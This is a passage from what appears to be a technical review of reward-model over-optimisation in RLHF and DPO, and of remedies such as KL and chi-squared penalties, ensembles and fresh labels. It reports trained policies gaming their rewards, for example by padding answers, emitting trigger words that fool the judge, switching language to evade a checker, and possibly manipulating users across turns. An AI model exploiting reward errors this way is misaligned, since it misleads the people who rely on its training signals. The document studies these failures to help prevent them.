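Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true quality of responses throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, this model labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while recording the gold score.

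They compared two ways of optimising. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in the main experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: the program draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This procedure moves the distribution of responses away from the original policy by a KL divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

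which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Using $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold score to zero at the start, they fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ have different values for each method. Roughly, $a$ reflects the early gains and $b$ the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If a best-of-n curve peaked at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 responses per prompt, losing the whole gain would take about 24 million responses per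 prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for it in this setting. The reinforcement learning formula has less support near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

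One prompt from the experiment asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the responses that best-of-n sampling selected with a small proxy:

| Responses sampled | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

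The search found the right answer early and then replaced it with worse ones that the proxy scored higher. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, so its scores for riddles were imperfect too. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and had a smaller $b$, which changed smoothly with the number of parameters. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Results from only two policy sizes are weak evidence about much larger models.

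Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

### Why the gold score falls

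Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose that a response's score is its true worth $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true worth of a response then rises with its score, but only by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of each extra point. If worth and error vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The gains would be disappointing, but they would never reverse.

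They attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better among the labelled responses, so the proxy learned to prefer length without limit. The policy would then write answers much longer than any the labellers saw, and at those lengths a longer answer is no longer reliably better. If larger networks generalise better, this explanation fits the finding that larger proxies have a smaller $b$, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

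*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that reverses the order of the best responses with one that reverses the order of the worst, and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors near the top. A reward model that ranks only the best 10 per cent of responses correctly can guide training almost as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence. The two reversals reorder responses within the top or bottom group. The error in the three-response example is more damaging because it moves C from the bottom to the top.

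The gold-standard design leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Labellers may prefer an answer that only looks correct, and a gold model trained on their choices would learn the same mistake. The gold and proxy models also have the same architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice. For both reasons, the measured gap could understate the real one.

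### Direct preference methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO and SLiC apply different loss functions to the same log ratios as DPO. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

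Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest models began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was the least affected method, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula above fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore show clearly that win rates rise and then fall, but don't establish which formula describes this pattern.

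Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses absent from the training data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. In the data, one person preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy makes these two responses equally likely. The policy could give each a probability of 50 per cent, or it could give each a negligible probability and nearly always write the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

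In ordinary RLHF, an overrated response becomes more likely because the policy sampled it and the reward model gave it a high score. In the DPO example, no score raises the probability of the third response, but the loss does not prevent that probability from rising.

### What over-optimised policies write

Length is the best-known example. People often prefer longer answers to concise ones, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that reward models learn this preference. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In the DPO experiments, smaller models relied on length more than larger ones. Correcting for length changed the point at which over-optimisation occurred but did not eliminate it, so length cannot be the only feature involved.

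A policy can also learn an expert's style without the substance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model for legal reasoning. Its responses became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. An early sign came between steps 15 and 45, when the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent.

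In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with rewards based on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess the models' responses to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much.

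With the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score on the medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The responses also became more uniform and template-like. Many rubrics share general criteria, such as "well-organized", so a formatting habit that the judge accepts as meeting such a criterion on one prompt can earn rewards on thousands of others.

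If the stronger judge were too strict by a constant amount, its curve would shift but not bend downwards, so a constant bias could not produce this pattern. But the bias might change as the responses change. If the judge increasingly disliked a style that readers didn't mind, the fall in its scores would overstate the loss of quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite the template-like responses as evidence against it.

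Some judges accept responses with no useful content. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, the judge tended to approve text that opened like a chain of reasoning, and after training, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Each of these runs was exploiting the judge's error within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge and didn't collapse, so whether a policy exploits an error can depend on which responses it samples.

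Process reward models have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against such a model lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its responses, which means that much of the improvement had been in wording.

The usual accuracy tests do not reliably identify vulnerable reward models before policy training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that answer directly, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. In the DPO experiments, a model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs by log ratio had little or no relation to the quality of its responses. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary, since proxies with equal validation loss seemed about equally robust. Their proxies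 all came from one family and learned from one gold model, which may explain the difference.

### Rewards that are wrong at random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask how much error a verifiable reward can contain before training fails. They treat responses as the arms of a bandit, grouping together those that use the same line of reasoning. A checker accepts correct responses with a probability called the true-positive rate (TPR) and incorrect ones with a probability called the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two is $J$:

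$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and a checker that flips a coin or accepts everything has a $J$ of 0. If $J$ is negative, the checker accepts incorrect responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

Let $p$ be the policy's probability of writing an incorrect response. The average reward is $q = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR}$, and subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of response gives the expected advantages:

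$$\text{correct: } \mathrm{TPR} - q = pJ, \qquad \text{incorrect: } \mathrm{FPR} - q = -(1-p)J$$

If $J$ is positive, correct responses have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative one, whatever the value of $p$. If $J$ is negative, the signs reverse. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and a step size of $\eta$, the probability of an incorrect response changes at the rate

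$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the expected gradient, and the other from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero and the policy eventually answers correctly every time. If $J$ is negative, the policy eventually answers incorrectly every time, and if $J$ is zero, training has no systematic effect. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change the rate of learning but not its "fate".

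They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping unit test results. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of 594 validation problems that the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8 per cent.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
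|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, or 1 minus the true-positive rate. The results agree well with the predicted threshold. Training improved the model somewhat even when the checker rejected 70 per cent of correct programs, while training with a slightly negative $J$ destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

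The claim about the final outcome has much less support. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end. They also estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but their equation implies a greater delay at high accuracy. With both error rates at 0.25, reducing the share of incorrect responses from 50 to 20 per cent takes about 2.1 times as long as with a perfect checker. Reducing it from 50 to 1 per cent takes nearly 5 times as long, so training with the noisy checker for a fixed number of steps produces a worse model.

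The equation also helps explain why the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ. Most of the policy's answers are wrong at first, so a checker with only false negatives gives very few rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the update. At the starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, this makes learning about 2.3 times as fast as with a checker that has only false positives.

In other experiments, models differed in how much random error they could tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. The sign of $J$ therefore does not predict the outcome for every model, even when the errors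 are unrelated to what the response says.

### Errors that repeat

The coding experiment flipped results at random, so no style of program could reliably earn undeserved rewards. A reward model, however, tends to make similar errors on similar responses, so the policy can learn to produce the kind of response that the reward model overrates.

$J$ can therefore change during training. Suppose a policy writes correct responses 50 per cent of the time, ordinary wrong ones 49 per cent of the time, and wrong ones with a special phrase 1 per cent of the time. The checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct responses, none of the ordinary wrong ones, and every response with the phrase. The false-positive rate is 1 in 50, so $J$ starts at 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88. As training removes the ordinary wrong responses, those with the phrase make up a growing share of the errors, so the false-positive rate approaches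 1 and $J$ approaches 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The policy that earns the most reward uses the phrase every time and never answers correctly.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the covariance between reward and correctness is $p(1-p)J$, so the threshold at $J = 0$ is a special case of the rule for the three-response example. In that example, a fixed reward model went from helpful to harmful as the policy changed. Treating $J$ as constant rules out such a change.

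Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and repeated errors directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task for which they could always compute the correct answer, and introduced different errors into the checker. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 per cent mostly delayed learning. Checkers that accepted certain wrong answers did more damage:

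| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay, while the model learns to avoid the format |
| Accepts answers that are approximately right | Levels off below the normal result |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off below the normal result |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

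With the "Certainly" error, the model added the word and mostly continued to reason correctly. With the "python" error, it wrote code that it could not run and then gave an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 per cent in that experiment, compared with 85.6 per cent for training with an accurate checker.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the phrase or habit that triggers the error appears at the start of training, and whether the responses that contain it are better or worse than average. They measure the second factor by averaging the true advantages of those responses. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while common ones with a positive average usually made accuracy level off. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear before they did any harm. In the three-response example, C appears 10 per cent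 of the time and its true worth is 0.3 below average, so by this account it belongs with the triggers that cause collapse.

The overall error rate predicted the results poorly. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Another accepted them on one side only. The second checker made strictly fewer errors but led to lower accuracy, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A third checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 1, but the models still improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses.

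These experiments used simple errors that the researchers designed, on a single arithmetic task. Real reward models have many errors at once, and their scores are not just 0 or 1. Not every repeated error does harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests accepted some wrong solutions. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. They also report that the share of wrong answers one checker caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent when stronger models wrote the responses. That comparison was between different models, and nobody has yet directly measured how quickly a single policy produces the same shift during training.

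## Do penalties, cautious scores and fresh labels prevent the exploitation?

Developers can use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, lower the scores they trust least, ask people to judge the policy's latest responses, or replace the reward model with a check on the responses. The KL penalty is the most common of these remedies, but it does not use information about where the reward model is wrong.

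### What the KL penalty limits

The best policy reweights the reference model's responses by the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, which depends only on the score, so an undeserved score of 4 has the same effect as a deserved one. In the three-response example with β at 2, the best policy still wrote the overrated response, C, almost three times as often as the reference model did. The penalty subtracts a term from the payoff but changes none of the five assumptions behind the bandit formulation, and the score still stands in for true worth.

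The KL penalty can still prevent a lot of damage. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and treated a larger reward model's score as the true score. The starting policy had a true score of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it to 16.81. They chose that coefficient using the true score, which developers can't do in practice.

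The penalty restricts how much probability the policy can move, but not which tokens it can change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is agreement with the most common answer among the model's own responses. This reward depends only on the final answer, whereas GRPO adds up a penalty over every token. If a token's probability under the reference model is $\rho$ times its probability under the policy, its penalty is $\rho - \log \rho - 1$ before multiplying by β. Suppose the answer is a single token and the policy raises its probability from 0.1 to nearly 1. The penalty is 1.4, or 0.014 points if β is 0.01, for a reward of up to 1 point. The same change at each of 200 reasoning tokens would incur 200 times the penalty. The policy can therefore learn to settle on one answer regardless of its reasoning, with little penalty. This argument shows that changing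 only the answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning too, but it does not establish how often this happens in training.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a small KL divergence guarantees that a policy can't gain much from errors. They found that it depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $u$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

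$$\lim_{u \to \infty} e^{au}\, P(X > u) = \infty \quad \text{for all } a > 0$$

Financial returns are a familiar example. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

If scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying below that divergence. To construct one, choose a high threshold $u$ and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $c/u$. These responses score at least $u$, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

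$$\frac{c}{u}\,\log \frac{c/u}{P(r > u)}$$

With heavy tails, this shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a heavy tail, where $P(r>u) = u^{-3}$, with a light one, where $P(r>u) = e^{-u}$. Both policies raise the average score by at least 10 points.

| The policy writes | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| A response scoring over 1,000, 1 per cent of the time | 0.15 | 9.9 |
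| A response scoring over 1 million, once in 100,000 responses | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

A policy needs a divergence of at least 7.6 to gain 10 points in the light-tailed case, but there is no such minimum in the heavy-tailed case. The formula for the best policy also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite for every value of the coefficient β, so increasing β doesn't help.

If true worth is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same average true worth, so the score can rise without limit while average true worth barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

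Light-tailed errors are much less harmful, provided they are independent of true worth. Let the score be true worth $V$ plus an error $X$, both normally distributed. The factor in the best policy then splits into two parts:

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

The second part does not affect the distribution of $V$, so true worth rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. True worth rises without limit as β shrinks.

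To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would gain only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Picking the best of about 1.7 million responses would gain much more at the same divergence.

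These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Training might also fail to find the policies in the theorem. A response with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear in a batch, so training could reach it only by generalising from similar responses.

If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why policies over-optimise. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that errors depend on true worth, as they do for C in the three-response example. They show that even errors that average zero at every level of true worth can do harm. In their example, true worth follows a standard normal distribution, and the score contains errors only for responses whose true worth lies between −1 and 1. Selecting ever higher scores then mostly selects mediocre responses with large errors. They give the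 limit of average true worth as 0, though it appears to be 1; in either case, average true worth stops rising. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Why some training runs drop the penalty

Several recent training methods leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025) explains that RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports two more arguments for dropping the penalty: the model can explore more, and training no longer requires keeping the reference model in memory.

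*CARE-RFT* (2026) explains that the penalty for departing from the reference model grows without limit as a token's probability under that model approaches zero, so it can overwhelm the reward where a new way of reasoning might appear. In the paper's experiments, training without the penalty brought larger gains on MATH, while training with it preserved the model's factual accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy).

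Dropping the penalty had drawbacks in other experiments too. *APO* (2025) trained models that process images as well as text. On a visual mathematics benchmark, the model without a penalty was ahead at most steps, but it later declined while the model with a penalty kept improving. The model with the penalty also did better on general benchmarks throughout. *Translation with Thought* (2026) found that translation models wrote much shorter and less informative text when β was 0. Quality was highest with β at 0.001 or 0.005 and slightly lower at 0.02 and 0.05.

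The case for dropping the penalty is therefore strongest when the reward is accurate and covers everything developers care about. A mathematics reward doesn't measure calibration or general knowledge, so a policy can lose them without losing any reward. The penalty protects such abilities by keeping the policy's whole output distribution close to the reference model's, though it also limits how much the trained ability improves.

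### Penalties that rise faster

The KL penalty belongs to a family called f-divergences, which apply a convex function $f$ to the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, and average the result over the reference model's responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies the theory of the family. The chi-squared divergence has attracted the most interest as a remedy for over-optimisation. It depends on the ratio itself, whereas KL divergence depends on the ratio's logarithm. If training makes a response 1,000 times more probable, the KL penalty for that response is 6.9β and the chi-squared penalty is about 1,000β.

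Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend combining the two penalties. If scores span a range of $R$ points, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$ times more probable. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are roughly 10 trillion and 31.

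In the three-response example, the reference model's true worth is 1.30, and the two penalties give the following best policies:

| β | Probability of C, KL | True worth, KL | Probability of C, combined | True worth, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

The combined penalty reaches a higher true worth than the KL penalty does at any β, because it heavily penalises a large increase in a rare response's probability but only lightly penalises a modest increase in B's. It doesn't remove the problem, since true worth still falls below 1.30 when β is 0.2. It would also hold C back if C deserved its score. *CARE-RFT* raises this objection to the KL penalty, and it applies more strongly to the combined penalty. A steeper penalty is more likely to help when rare,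 high-scoring responses are usually mistakes rather than discoveries. They are more often mistakes with a learned reward model than with an accurate check.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true worth under a chi-squared penalty. Let $q$ be the correlation between score and true worth under the starting policy, and let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta w$ be the changes in the average score and the average true worth, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

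$$\Delta w \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\Big(\Delta r - \sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence from the starting policy. For the combined policy with β at 1 in the table, the bound guarantees that true worth rises by at least 0.03, and it actually rises by 0.05. For the KL policy with the same β, the bound allows a fall of up to 0.07, and the actual fall is 0.06. Developers could estimate $q$ by having people rate a sample of the starting policy's responses. The bound can be too low to guarantee any improvement, but when it is positive, true worth must have risen.

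The theorem covers any MDP. It uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. When a task consists of a single response, the occupancy measure is the distribution of responses, so a penalty on it is the same as a penalty on the policy's choices. The two penalties differ in longer tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the starting policy scored −72,600, training with a KL penalty on individual actions gave −73,400, and training with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600.

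In RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues measured only a small benefit from using a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty. With the best coefficient for each, the median true score was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs with KL (0.27). Results varied less with chi-squared (0.07).

Huang and colleagues found a larger difference in how well training tolerates poorly chosen settings. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by adding the ratio to the log ratio. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, three times for each setting, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent.

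| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The same β gives a stronger penalty under χPO, so the rows do not compare penalties of equal strength. When each method uses its best setting, the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared term helps mainly when developers train for too long or set β too low, which they may well do when they can't observe true worth.

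### Cautious scores

A reward model's score is more reliable for some responses than for others. Developers can therefore replace each score with a pessimistic estimate, such as the score minus a multiple of its uncertainty. An upper confidence bound algorithm adds the uncertainty instead, which makes sense when a new label will correct the estimate. A fixed reward model gets no such correction, so the policy does better to avoid responses that might be overrated. Cautious scoring relies less on the assumption that the score reflects a response's true worth, but it still keeps the score function fixed.

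The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Suppose three models score B at about 2 and score C at 1, 4 and 7. C's average is 4, so ordinary training favours it. Using the lowest score instead gives C a 1, which puts B ahead. But if C is very long and all three models learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they might score it at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Using the lowest score would then offer almost no protection, because C would still score higher than B.

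Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that policies still exploit errors shared by all the models in an ensemble. Disagreement between the models can reveal errors caused by random variation in training, but not errors that every model learns from the same data or labellers.

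A chi-squared penalty is a form of caution that needs no ensemble. Huang and colleagues show that a reward model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

times its typical error on the reference model's responses. The penalty therefore charges the policy roughly in line with how wrong its scores could be. KL divergence doesn't limit the error in this way.

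An example with four responses and two possible reward functions illustrates the difference. The reference model writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses once in 2,000 times, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth response, worth 0, makes up the rest. If the data contain 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that they include neither rare response, and the reward model may then get the two the wrong way round. If it does and β is 0.07, the best policy under the KL penalty writes the worthless rare response 56 per cent of the time. Under the combined penalty, the best policy writes it 0.4 per cent of the time and nearly always writes the safe response. A larger β would protect the KL policy, but in general it would also keep the policy too close to the reference model.

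This guarantees that the policy χPO trains falls short of any other policy by at most an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and depends only on how well the data cover that other policy. DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might produce. Huang and colleagues also prove that a popular fix for DPO, adding a term that rewards imitating the responses in the data, does not achieve χPO's guarantee for general language models.

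The theoretical guarantee requires a number of comparisons that grows as $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the score range. This factor is about 3,000 for a range of 2 points and 485 million for a range of 5. Choosing the best β requires knowing the responses' true worth. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind.

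### Fresh labels

Fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses can correct an error in the reward model, whereas penalties and cautious scores only limit the damage from it. In the three-response example with β at 1, the best policy writes C 59 per cent of the time, so people would soon be comparing C with A. The two are equally good, so each would win half the time, and a refitted reward model would lower C's score from 4 to 1. The best policy would then write B 54 per cent of the time, and its true worth would rise from 1.24 to 1.54. The highest true worth in the table of penalties is about 1.37.

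Refitting drops the assumption that the score function stays fixed. The evidence on how often developers need to refit is indirect. Two rounds of labels are enough under the ideal conditions of Zhao and colleagues' theorem, whereas Asghari and colleagues refitted after every 64 comparisons. The policies that Gupta and Joshi describe were exploiting a judge's error within about 170 steps, so a refit after 1,000 steps would have come too late. In the rubric experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked later, around step 240. A schedule based on how far the policy has moved would therefore suit both cases better than a fixed number of steps.

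Human labels are expensive, and developers often have older reward models that are partly right, such as one trained for another language. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines these models with fresh labels. It estimates the value of the best policy for each old reward model and of a policy trained on the fresh labels so far, then collects many of its new labels on responses from the policy with the highest estimate. The old reward models speed up learning at first without limiting the final result, because the policy trained on fresh labels takes over once it surpasses theirs. Leaving out constants, this happens after about $W^2/\Delta^2$ labels, where $W$ is the number of old reward models and $\Delta$ is the shortfall of the best one. With four models and a shortfall of 0.1, that is 1,600 labels.

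The method relies on the fact that, under the KL-penalised objective, a policy with a nearly optimal value must also cover the best policy's responses. A coverage coefficient of 1 means the two policies are identical. If scores range from 0 to 1, β is 1 and the policy's value is within 0.01 of the best, the coefficient is at most 1.09. With β at 0.1, the limit rises to about 49 million, so the guarantee is almost useless at that setting. The experiments used a simpler algorithm, which picks policies by their win rates, to train an 80-million-parameter model to summarise news. A larger reward model replaced human labellers, and the paper reports that the algorithm was effective.

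Fresh labels can't correct mistakes that the labellers share, because each new round of comparisons will contain the same mistakes.

### Checks in place of a reward model

DAPO avoids a learned reward model because policies often exploit one. Its reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known correct answer and −1 otherwise. Verifiable rewards like this one restrict training to tasks where a response's score nearly matches its true worth, which makes the last of the five assumptions more plausible. They also have an upper limit, so the heavy-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues warn about can't arise.

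The rewards still have false positives. The decimal arithmetic experiments showed how far a policy can exploit a faulty checker, but even a flawless comparison of answers does not test how the model reached them. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess without any reasoning gets the full reward a quarter of the time. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO and a small β drifted towards minimal answers that were still rewarded, some with no reasoning at all. The paper attributes this to GRPO's length bias, which favours short correct answers. DAPO, which gives every token equal weight in the loss, reduced the problem, so the training algorithm was partly at fault.

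Many tasks have no known answer to compare with, so developers have tried rewards that the model generates itself, such as its certainty about its own text. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four measures of certainty on programming problems. A model can become more certain without writing better programs, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, response length collapsed during training. A KL penalty with β at 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty kept responses more varied under two of the measures but did not substantially improve final accuracy.

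## Should training count what happens after the response?

In a conversation, each response affects what the person writes next, and even a perfectly accurate score for a single response can miss that effect. Standard RLHF ignores it, because the training program draws the next prompt from a fixed collection whatever the policy has just written. Training on whole conversations would let a policy learn to prepare for later turns. It would also reward the policy for manipulating what the person writes in those turns, so some researchers see training on single responses as a safeguard.

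### Responses that pay off later

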